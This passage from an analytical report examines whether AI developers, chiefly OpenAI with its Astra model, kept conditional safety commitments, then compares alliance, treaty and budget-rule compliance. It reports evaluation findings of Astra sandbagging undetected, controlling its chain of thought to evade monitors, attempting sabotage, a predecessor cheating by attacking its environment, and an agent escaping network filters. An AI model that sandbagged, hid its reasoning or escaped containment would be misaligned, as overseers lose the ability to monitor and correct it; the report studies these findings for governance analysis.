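| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient | A halt until OpenAI had specified Critical standards |
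| 3 September | Released Astra with restricted cyber functions | Adequate safeguards before deployment |

### Whether OpenAI halted

OpenAI's leaders told reporters that the company had followed its procedure for a Critical model, which was to halt development until it had suitable safeguards. In its own posts, OpenAI described a narrower halt, in which some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements and continued while other workloads waited. Axios reported that OpenAI would "slow down development" as its framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt".

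OpenAI has a good argument that it had no duty to halt in the weeks before September. The duty applies to a model that has reached Critical, and until 1 September OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out for Astra. By the time it declared that Astra had reached Critical, it had decided what protection such a model needed and judged that Astra had it. On this reading, the duty to halt began and ended on 1 September.

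If that reading is right, the rule does very little for outsiders. A developer that chooses when to declare a threshold crossed can always build its safeguards and restart its training first. OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it designated Astra, and may well have known by then that it would make the designation.

The opposite reading is that a company that cannot rule out Critical must stop everything. OpenAI fell short of this, but by less than it seems, because some of the work that continued was the testing and safety research needed to end a halt. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. The framework has no exception for such work, but without it a halt might never end.

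OpenAI never published a document labelled as its Critical standard. Its September post comes closest, requiring safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious users from attacking hardened systems with Astra, and to detect and contain the model's own unauthorised actions quickly. These are aims that an outsider could not use to show that a safeguard was too weak. OpenAI slowed down and strengthened its protections before releasing the model, so it kept the obligation in substance, but only on a generous reading of "halt".

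### A declaration that OpenAI could have avoided

The strongest evidence of OpenAI's good faith is that it declared the threshold crossed. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report published with the release, contains plenty of material that the company could have used to argue that the threshold had not been crossed.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was too high because some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two zero-days during the test.

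OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and some standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

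Irregular, an outside security lab, got more ambiguous results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges that Irregular built around real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top tier. The definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and flaws of "all severity levels". A company that wanted to avoid the Critical designation could have cited Irregular's results and argued that a browser and an operating system were not "many".

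With Astra, OpenAI did the opposite of what critics accused it of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex seven months earlier, when it relied on a narrow reading of its rule. Since then, the Hugging Face attack had made it much harder for OpenAI to argue that its models were harmless, and by September the designation no longer threatened to stop Astra's release. A company that sells AI to security teams may even benefit from announcing that its model is the best yet at hacking.

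OpenAI did not raise the threshold before judging Astra, and the system card uses the April 2025 definition almost word for word. Raising it first, as part of the rewrite announced on 18 August, would have been more suspicious. The rewrite could still weaken the rule for later models. OpenAI said the new approach "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework, which could mean keeping the duty to halt or replacing it.

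### Were the safeguards good enough?

OpenAI had to protect against malicious users and against Astra itself. To guard against malicious users, it trained Astra to refuse more requests for forbidden help with hacking. In OpenAI's tests built from jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made ten independent attempts of that quality would still have about a 59 percent chance of getting past Astra's own refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore added classifiers, account monitoring and stricter limits for users it considers high-risk.

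OpenAI also withheld Astra's most advanced cyber functions from the public. A small group of testers got them first, and defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to OpenAI, the version with ordinary safeguards completed 2.4 percent of requests to demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92 percent. For authorised simulated attacks, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 percent. Complying also burdened agencies and businesses that had made no commitment themselves. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted that the restriction would block some of their legitimate work to fix their own systems.

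The evidence about Astra's behaviour is more mixed. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. But Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and Astra was much better at controlling what it wrote there. When chains of similar, moderate length were compared, Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for its predecessor.

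When testers told Astra to underperform on an evaluation and avoid detection, it usually succeeded. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried this unprompted, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Monitors that could also see Astra's actions did much better, and caught nearly all of its attempts to sabotage OpenAI's systems when told to. However, OpenAI's production monitoring sometimes did not give such an attempt a high enough priority to alert the security team immediately. The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute had limited time and did not test whether Astra could actually do so.

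The framework requires that, if a Critical model can undermine its safeguards, OpenAI's case for those safeguards must be "robust to the discovered capability". OpenAI argued that Astra was less inclined to misbehave than earlier models and could not hide complicated reasoning inside innocent text. Both points are relevant, but the first rests partly on tests, which are less trustworthy when a model can underperform without being caught. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of these limitations, adding that an absence of observed failures did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings.

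Reasonable people could disagree about whether this met the standard. Outsiders tested Astra's capabilities, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. They relied on an internal report, and the public saw only a summary of it.

### Pausing without a clear duty to pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be working with a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to OpenAI's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause was to last until OpenAI confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further, and it ended on 1 October.

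*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the wider pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI attributed the pause to the network gap, but the wider pause came five days after the network incident, so public pressure may have affected its timing. It lasted about six days, and only the affected run stopped for the full eleven.

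No capability threshold triggered this pause, but it was less voluntary than it looks, because continuing Astra-class training as before would have been hard to defend. OpenAI's safety case for this work assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption had turned out to be false. When safeguards do not work as expected, the framework requires OpenAI only to review them. But it also bars a Critical model from remaining in development without adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had declared a model Critical three weeks earlier.

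This pause was broader than the one in August, which had exempted work that met the new controls. OpenAI also faced no prospect of regulation that would force it to pause. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again.

Anthropic's delay was closer to a free choice. On 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. By then, Anthropic's rules required a pause only in two rare circumstances, both of which depended on its competitors, and the company did not claim that either applied.

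The AI Futures Project's median estimate was that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, about 5 to 7 percent of six weeks, so the length of a pause can greatly overstate its effect. OpenAI's pauses may have had a similarly small effect on its overall progress, since smaller experiments continued in August and the September pause was short. But a delay can be worthwhile without slowing the field much if the company uses it to fix a real weakness, as OpenAI apparently did with its network filters.

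### The price of complying

No company has published how much money these measures cost. OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", which is plausible but impossible to check.

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. The system first uses classifiers to check the model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word), then passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that an alert about a serious breach is false, they are expected to stop the work.

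The 20 percent overhead for monitoring applies only to running the models that OpenAI monitors, so Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, overstates it by describing it as a fifth of all the company's computing power. If running those models took up half of that computing power, the overhead would be 10 percent of the total. It is still a large and continuing expense, and OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools.

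Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the promise delayed Astra's release. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, but it had not announced an earlier release date. It would have spent some of those weeks on testing anyway, and the Hugging Face attack would have forced it to rebuild its security even if Astra had been less capable at hacking.

These costs were serious but bearable, so in the simple model from earlier, R and V could plausibly exceed C. Safety staff were leaving, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a delay expensive but another attack potentially worse. Sam Altman gave a simpler reason, that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities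 outpaced safety. All of these reasons may be true, and we can't tell from the outcome which mattered most.

OpenAI paused even though its main rival, Anthropic, carried on. Four days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Freedman expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts lasted, and OpenAI did restart the large run ten days after announcing that it was on hold.

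### Whether the cheap promises fared better

| Obligation or expectation | Likely burden | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: misuse safeguards under ASL-3 | Extra computing and some unhappy customers | In place at release |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 security against insiders | Restrictions on engineers who need access | Narrowed eight days before release |
| OpenAI: safeguards before releasing a Critical model | Heavy monitoring, weeks of work and a restricted product | In place at release, though their adequacy is disputable |
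| OpenAI: halt development at Critical | Potentially the whole model | Partial pauses, with the largest run restarted before the declaration |
| OpenAI: update the framework before any model reached Critical | Mostly staff time | Not done in time |

Anthropic and OpenAI met the manageable requirements more fully than the demanding ones, as the compliance condition predicts. Both released their models with extensive protection against misuse, but Anthropic exempted the insiders who were hardest to stop, and OpenAI did not carry out a complete halt. The companies adjusted their obligations at the margin instead of abandoning them.

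The last row is an exception, because updating a document was by far the least demanding item, yet OpenAI did not do it before Astra reached Critical. OpenAI had only said it expected to make the update, so missing it broke no promise. But it meant that OpenAI had to interpret a rule it had planned to clarify, and had to do so after the model was finished. Developers can evidently neglect an easy task when nothing forces them to attend to it, just as Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers.

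The five rows are also much weaker evidence than they appear. They come from two companies and two models, the burden of each requirement is a guess, and the requirements a company finds hardest are also the ones outsiders examine most closely.

### The thresholds nobody declares

Outsiders can see how a developer responds to a crossed threshold only after the developer declares it crossed, and a developer is more likely to do so when it can bear the consequences. Suppose ten models cross a threshold. For four of them, the safeguards are nearly ready, so the developers declare the crossing and comply. For the other six, the safeguards are years away, and the developers decide that the tests are inconclusive. The public record would show compliance in all four declared cases, although developers met the obligation for only four of the ten models.

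A developer can also drop an obligation before its trigger fires, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment. That commitment was therefore never recorded as one that a developer accepted, triggered and failed to keep.

Letting an outside evaluator with full access announce that a model had crossed a threshold would remove some of this bias, because the developer would no longer control whether or when its conduct became a test case. Requiring developers to record the date staff first suspected a crossing would also help, because outsiders could then see what training took place between the suspicion and the announcement. OpenAI came fairly close to this in August by publishing its doubts about Astra within a day.

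Two leading developers declared a threshold crossed when adequate safeguards were weeks or months away, and they built most of those safeguards and accepted some delay. No developer has yet declared a threshold crossed when the required safeguards were years away, so the record doesn't show what a developer would do in that case.

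## How often states honour conditional obligations

AI developers have rarely declared that a demanding threshold has been crossed, so there are too few cases to calculate how often they keep their conditional safety promises. States have accepted conditional obligations for centuries, and researchers have counted how often states honoured many of those that came due.

### Defence pacts

In a defence pact, each member promises to help the others fight if they are attacked. The promise requires little of members in peacetime but may require them to go to war once the trigger fires. An invasion is much easier to observe than a model's ability to help a novice build a weapon, so it is harder for members to deny that the trigger has fired.

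The first statistical studies found that allies honoured their pacts in only 27 or 23 percent of cases, according to *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) notes that many pacts apply only to a particular enemy or region, and that many do not require members to fight. As a member of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, for example, the United States was obliged to respond only to communist aggression, so it did not have to help Pakistan against India in 1971. When Leeds and colleagues took such terms into account, the share of pacts honoured rose to 74.5 percent.

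Berkemeier and Fuhrmann applied the same approach to a longer period in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018) and got a much lower figure.

| Study | Period | Pacts counted | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Defence, offence and non-aggression | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | All types | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defence only | 41.2% |

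Both teams counted a pact as honoured if a member kept its promise to fight beside its partner or stay neutral, or if it fought beside its partner after promising only neutrality. They counted it as broken if the member fought against its partner or failed to provide the help it had promised. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann looked only at interstate wars with at least 500 battle deaths in a year. They counted a state as taking part if it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100.

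The period explains much of the difference. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, attacks triggered defence pacts 59 times before 1945 and 43 times from 1945 to 2003. States honoured 41.2 percent of these obligations, or 42 of 102. Storm also quotes a rate of 13.95 percent without giving its period, and this matches six of the 43 later cases. If the figure refers to those cases, states honoured 36 of the 59 earlier obligations, or 61 percent. The remaining gap may come partly from the mix of pacts, because a state can keep a promise of non-aggression by doing nothing.

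A newer estimate lies between the two. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, find that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that wars triggered over two centuries. They find lower reliability after the Second World War, especially in alliances with many members, but the low figure for those alliances comes from a few closely related cases.

The American record shows how much a few cases can matter. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data imply that the United States honoured none of its alliance commitments after 1945. Storm checked the treaties and found five cases in which the United States arguably had a duty to defend another state. Two of the five come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both sides under two different treaties, so it could not have fought for one without fighting against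 the other.

Another case is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan's government. American warships escorted Taiwan's supply convoys, but the United States did not join the fighting, so its commitment counts as broken in the data. Yet escorting convoys fits the wording of most American bilateral defence treaties, which require each side only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes".

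Calculating a rate for AI developers would raise the same problem, with far fewer cases. A reader could count OpenAI's partial pauses in 2026 as either compliance or a failure to halt, depending on how strictly they judged them. With only two or three cases, that choice could change the rate by 50 or 33 percentage points.

### Attackers choose which pacts to test

Governments that plan to attack would rather face one country than two, so they have reason to pick victims whose allies look unlikely to help. The pacts tested in war are therefore not typical of all pacts. Johnson and Wolford (2022), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, find evidence that unreliable alliances are especially likely to become targets in disputes. They also find that these disputes are the least likely to escalate, which they attribute to members being willing to concede when they doubt that help will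 come.

These two effects push the measured rate in opposite directions. Suppose that allies would honour all 80 firm pacts in a group of 100 and none of the 20 weak ones. Aggressors threaten countries protected by four of the firm pacts and ten of the weak ones. If all 14 threats led to war, allies would honour four of the 14 pacts, or 29 percent. If six of the countries with weak pacts gave in before any fighting, only eight pacts would be tested, and allies would honour four of them, or 50 percent. Both rates are well below the 80 percent of all pacts that allies would honour.

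Selection may also have become stronger over time. By Storm's count, wars tested 53 percent of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19 percent of those active from 1945 to 2003. An alliance that deters every attack is never tested, so it cannot raise the recorded rate. NATO is not among the tested alliances. Its members have invoked their mutual defence clause only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the data exclude that case because the attackers were not a state.

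There is less reason to expect this kind of selection among AI thresholds, because no adversary picks out the developer with the weakest resolve. If developers declare a threshold crossed mainly when they can bear the consequences, as the previous section describes, their record would look better than it is. Because the record of defence pacts may look worse than it is, a rate of 50 or 75 percent for allies does not give even a rough upper or lower limit for developers.

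The factors that predict a broken pact may be more useful than the rate itself. Leeds (2003) argues in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* that states rarely form alliances they expect to break, so violations should follow changes after signing or occur where breaking a promise has fewer consequences. Data for 1816 to 1944 support this. States were more likely to break a pact if their power or policymaking process had changed since they signed it, and major powers and non-democracies were also more likely to break one.

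Nieman and Gibler dispute the finding about democracies. They argue that democracies look like better allies only because they tend to arise in peaceful surroundings, where allies seldom call on them. That would explain why democracies break few pacts in total, but less obviously why they would honour a larger share of the pacts that wars trigger.

Within a year of adopting a policy, an AI developer may go from follower to leader or replace the executives who wrote it. Either change would be a good reason for outsiders to ask the company to reaffirm its commitments before a trigger fires, when a refusal would still give them useful information.

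### How often states leave treaties

A party can also escape an obligation by leaving the agreement that contains it. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications, or roughly one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. States had withdrawn from only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945. Withdrawal was still more common than lawyers had assumed, and from 1975 onwards a state left a treaty about once every ten days.

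Many of these departures had little to do with reneging. Helfer describes foreign ministries leaving obsolete treaties as housekeeping, and states automatically leaving labour and shipping conventions when they ratify newer versions. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counts only cases in which one state leaves while the others remain bound, and finds 572 withdrawals against 74,255 ratifications from 1945 to 2010, or one for every 130. This narrower definition probably explains much of the sixfold difference between the two rates.

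*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three or four a year across all countries. By some calculations, governments do not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to leave, and about half of the states that do leave later return.

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mostly as a last attempt to bargain for change. The states likeliest to leave are those whose preferences have moved away from the other members' and those that are losing power, which have reason to press their demands before they grow weaker. Populism and nationalism are not consistent predictors. Nor is contagion the norm, although Schmidt cites earlier work by the same pair for the claim that one departure makes others more likely. Both could be true, since a departure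 could double the chance of another and still leave it very small.

Researchers disagree about whether stricter agreements drive members away. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawal. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a dissertation that used machine learning to classify a large collection of treaties, finds that states are more likely to leave treaties that have precise terms or delegate authority, while procedures for settling disputes may make them less likely to leave. One possible reason is that a vague obligation lets an unhappy member reinterpret it and stay. If the same is true of AI, replacing "substantial uplift" with a number could lead to fewer quiet reinterpretations and more open withdrawals, which outsiders could at least see.

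States that withdraw from a treaty usually lose a modest amount of cooperation from its remaining members. Schmidt compared how states treated a departing country before and after 222 first withdrawals from treaties. In the following seven years, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with that country than they otherwise would have. States outside the treaty did not respond similarly, though they also knew about the withdrawal. More prominent withdrawals had larger effects, and only withdrawals from security and economic treaties reduced cooperation on other subjects.

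This suggests that R, what a party loses by reneging, depends more on the people it lets down than on its general reputation. An AI developer that has persuaded few people to rely on its promise may lose very little by breaking it.

### Why rare exits do not show that states keep costly promises

Most ratifications never require a state to do anything difficult, for the reasons that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom gave, but they still count in the rates of one withdrawal per 21 or 130 ratifications. Those rates therefore don't show that states keep nearly all their promises.

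Counts of treaty withdrawals leave out states that break a burdensome obligation without leaving the treaty. Helfer stresses that withdrawal and breach are different choices. A state that withdraws usually gives notice and lawfully frees itself from later duties, but it loses its say in the treaty's future. A state in breach remains a member and may hope that nobody notices, though the other members may lawfully retaliate if they do.

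Suppose that 1,000 ratifications produce 40 occasions on which a treaty demands something burdensome. The state withdraws on 20 of these occasions, stays but secretly violates the treaty on 12, and complies on eight. Only 2 percent of ratifications end in withdrawal, even though states comply with only 20 percent of the burdensome demands. Researchers can calculate the compliance rate only if they can identify the 40 occasions, which is why data on defence pacts are more informative here than data on treaty membership.

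The same mistake is possible with AI policies. Checking only whether developers' safety frameworks still exist would show a high survival rate, but it would miss a company that kept its framework on its website after removing its promise to stop.

### The European Union's deficit limit

Like capability thresholds, European budget rules contain explicit numbers. The Maastricht Treaty limits a member state's annual deficit to 3 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP), and its debt to 60 percent of GDP unless the debt is falling fast enough. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added deadlines and a process that could lead to fines for countries that use the euro. The European Commission monitored national budgets, but the countries' own finance ministers had to vote to proceed at each main stage.

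Germany had pushed hard for the EU's Stability and Growth Pact in the 1990s. By 2003, both Germany and France had exceeded the deficit limit of 3 percent of GDP, and EU finance ministers had declared their deficits excessive. That November, the European Commission asked the ministers to give both countries formal notice, the last stage before sanctions. Each government could vote on the other's case but not on its own. On 25 November, the proposals failed to win the required majority. The ministers instead agreed to suspend both proceedings in return for promises from France and Germany to bring their deficits below the limit by 2005.

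The figures were public, the ministers had accepted them earlier in the year, and nobody denied that the trigger had fired. The ministers stopped because the next step was unpleasant for two large members whose goodwill the others needed, and because some of the others could expect to exceed the limit themselves one day. In July 2004, the European Court of Justice annulled the ministers' decision to suspend the proceedings but did not order them to adopt what the Commission had proposed. In 2005, having failed to enforce the pact, governments revised it to allow more exceptions and longer deadlines.

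There was a serious case for changing the rule, because cutting a deficit during a slump can make the slump worse. Romano Prodi, then president of the Commission, had called the pact "stupid" in 2002. But governments knew about recessions when they wrote the pact, and they had included an exception for severe ones. Between 1997 and 2003 they learned mainly that the limit could apply to France and Germany.

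Countries complied with the EU's main numerical fiscal rules in only slightly more than half of cases between 1998 and 2019, according to the secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, an advisory body. Even that figure overstates how well governments keep their promises, because a government that runs a surplus during a boom counts as complying without sacrificing anything. Excluding the easy years would give a better estimate of how governments behave when the rules require something of them, and the rate would probably be lower.

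The reported figures were also sometimes unreliable. In 2009, a new Greek government announced that the year's deficit would be above 12 percent of GDP, when the previous official forecast had been below 4 percent. A numerical threshold is much less useful if the party it binds also supplies the measurement.

In 2011, the EU adopted rules that made fines harder to block. Ministers now needed a majority to stop a proposed fine, whereas before they had needed one to impose it. The first real test of this change for excessive deficits came in 2016, with Spain and Portugal. The ministers agreed that both countries had failed to take effective action, but the Commission then recommended fines of zero, and the ministers accepted. The new rule had moved the decisive choice to the Commission, which was no more willing to punish a member than the ministers had been.

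AI companies that agree to a joint pause could face the same difficulty if they judge one another's compliance, since each would have to consider that it might be accused next. The comparison is limited because European governments are partners with many shared interests, while an AI company might be glad to see a rival punished. A rival may therefore judge more strictly, but it is also less impartial.

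### Medicare's automatic cuts

The US Balanced Budget Act of 1997 created a formula for the fees that Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people, paid to doctors. The formula, called the sustainable growth rate, set a target for total spending on doctors' services that depended partly on economic growth. If spending exceeded the target, fees would fall automatically to bring it back, unless Congress passed a new law to prevent the cut.

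The first cut, of 4.8 percent, took effect in 2002. The formula called for another cut every year from 2003 to 2015, and Congress overrode each one. In 2010 Congress missed several deadlines but restored doctors' fees retroactively. After passing 17 temporary fixes, it repealed the formula in April 2015 with large majorities in both parties.

Each override made the next cut harder to accept, because most overrides postponed the reduction instead of cancelling it. Suppose a formula calls for a 5 percent cut each year, and the legislature skips five cuts without changing the formula's target. Fees would then have to fall by 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, all at once to meet the target. Medicare followed roughly this path, and by 2015 doctors faced a cut of about 21 percent.

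Congress let the formula work in one of 14 years, or 7 percent of the time. That figure is not a reliable base rate for automatic rules. The years are not independent, because they involve one formula, one legislature and one growing shortfall, so they are closer to a single failure that lasted 13 years. Researchers who study famous failures are also more likely to find this formula than a rule that worked and that nobody wrote about.

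Congress also had some good reasons for the overrides. The formula cut every doctor's fees when doctors as a group provided too much care, so an individual doctor gained nothing by providing less. A deep cut might also have led some doctors to stop treating Medicare patients. And Congress usually paid for the overrides with savings elsewhere, often in the health budget, which preserved some of the spending restraint the formula was meant to provide.

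An automatic default can therefore hold for a small cut and fail for a large one, especially if the same body can change it at any time. An AI developer might release one model with its security work unfinished and promise to catch up before the next. If the next model needs even stronger security, the developer has to make two sets of improvements at once, and a delay that would have been short the first time becomes long. A rule that let a developer postpone a safeguard would work better if it also stopped the developer from training a more capable model until it had caught up.

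## Case histories of treaty exits and disputed triggers

Most treaties in the cases below let members leave and set few conditions for doing so. A government that expects a promise to become burdensome can therefore often escape it lawfully if it acts in time.

### The legal ways out

The United Nations' 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* requires states to perform their treaties in good faith. A state may leave a treaty only as the treaty or the Convention allows. If the treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, a state may leave only if the other parties consent, the parties meant to permit withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In the last two cases, it must give at least twelve months' notice.

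Withdrawal clauses vary in how much warning they require and in what the departing state has to explain.

| Treaty | Notice | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa landmine convention | Six months, or until the end of any armed conflict the state is then fighting | An explanation of the state's reasons |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | One year | None |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Three months | The "extraordinary events" that jeopardised the state's supreme interests |
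| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Six months | The same |

A "supreme interests" clause lets a state leave a treaty if the state itself "decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardized those interests, which makes the test less demanding than it looks. The American Society of International Law's *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty* (2001) notes that this wording appears to make each party the judge of its own case, and that the ABM Treaty had no mechanism for evaluating the decision. To withdraw, a state only has to submit a written statement and wait out the notice period.

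The notice period still matters because the state must keep its obligations until it ends. Before then, the other members can negotiate, and the state can revoke its notice. Leaving does not cancel liabilities the state has already incurred.

Another party's material breach can also release a state. The Vienna Convention defines a material breach as repudiating the treaty without authority or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If a treaty has only two parties, the injured one may then end it. In a larger treaty, a member may suspend its own obligations if one party's breach "radically changes the position of every party". Disarmament treaties fit this description well, and a joint pause on AI development probably would too, because one participant's secret training run would put all the others at a disadvantage.

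### Why a foreseen trigger is a poor excuse

A state that cannot use a withdrawal clause or point to a breach may claim that circumstances have fundamentally changed. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows this only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the extent of their remaining obligations. A state may not rely on a change that its own breach caused.

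The International Court of Justice applied these tests in the *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, and in May 1992 it gave six days' notice that it was terminating the treaty. It argued that communism had ended, the project had become less profitable, and scientists and lawmakers had learned more about protecting the environment.

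The Court rejected all of this. It thought the political conditions of 1977 were not closely enough tied to a project for producing energy and controlling floods. Profits might have fallen, but not enough to transform the parties' obligations. The environmental developments were not completely unforeseen, and the treaty contained articles that let the parties adapt the project to them. Those articles made it harder for either government to claim later that it had not expected change.

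It is even harder to claim that an unforeseen event excuses a party when that event is the trigger of a conditional obligation. The parties wrote the trigger into the text, so they plainly foresaw that it might fire and can't call it unforeseen when it does. A developer that promised to pause if a model could automate research may be astonished when one does, but it made the promise to cover that event.

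Although the trigger itself was foreseen, other circumstances may not have been, such as the inconclusive tests that surprised Anthropic and METR. Even then, the Danube judgment suggests that a court would not excuse a party just because its obligation had become more burdensome than it hoped. Article 62 binds only states, but its reasoning also applies to companies, because people relied on the promise for the case that has now arisen.

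Hungary also pleaded necessity. The Court said that necessity could at most excuse a state from performing while the emergency lasted. The treaty would survive, and the duty to perform would resume afterwards. AI developers have used changed conditions much more broadly, to delete commitments altogether, which leaves no duty to resume.

A state that relies on breach or changed circumstances must also notify the other parties and, unless the matter is especially urgent, wait at least three months before acting. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. Even a state that is right about the change may therefore be unable to release itself immediately.

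### Leaving the landmine ban before a war

The Ottawa convention of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". This was a light obligation for Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland while war seemed unlikely. Latvia told the United Nations (2025) that it had complied with the convention since joining in 2005 and had destroyed its stockpile by 2010.

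Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the obligation much more burdensome. Russia had never joined the convention and used mines extensively, so a member fighting Russia would lack a weapon that Russia had. All five states border Russia. They gave notice between 27 June and 20 August 2025, and all had left by 20 February 2026.

Their explanations were frank. Estonia cited a "deteriorated security situation" and the need for the broadest possible freedom of action in its notice to the United Nations (2025). Poland complained in its notice (2025) that enemies could exploit the "military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Finland wrote in its notice (2025) that leaving would let it bring mines back into its defences. None of them needed to prove an unforeseen change, because the withdrawal clause required them only to give reasons.

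They may also have learned something relevant. The Swedish defence research institute FOI, in *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), attributes Finland's reversal on mines mainly to a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine. It also cites political shifts in Finland and the United States, and Finland's population and economy. If mines proved more useful against a Russian assault than Finland had thought when it joined the treaty, that would be evidence about the rule itself as well as the burden of following it.

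Campaigners disagreed. In a statement quoted by Mines Action Canada (2025), Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, called it "remarkably bad faith" to leave just as conflict might be approaching. A weapons ban matters most in wartime, so a state that observes it only in peacetime gives up very little. Finland and Poland joined in 2012, four years after Russia invaded Georgia, so they knew that Russia sometimes attacked its neighbours. The five states left lawfully and explained their reasons openly, but when they joined they could have considered the danger that later led them to leave.

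The other members of the Mine Ban Treaty responded mildly. At their annual meeting in December 2025, they expressed "regret" and called the departures a setback, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said afterwards that this was too weak.

Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start producing anti-personnel mines, and Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026) puts Finland's planned purchase at about €100 a mine. Sweden, Finland's close military partner, remains a member of the Ottawa Convention and interprets it strictly, so FOI expects the two armies to have trouble working together.

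Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines in 2025, the most since 2020. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) gives the same total but includes casualties from other explosive remnants of war. The five exits could have contributed almost nothing to the rise, since three took effect in the last week of 2025 and the other two later. Global Rift counts 162 remaining treaty members.

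### Why Ukraine could not do the same

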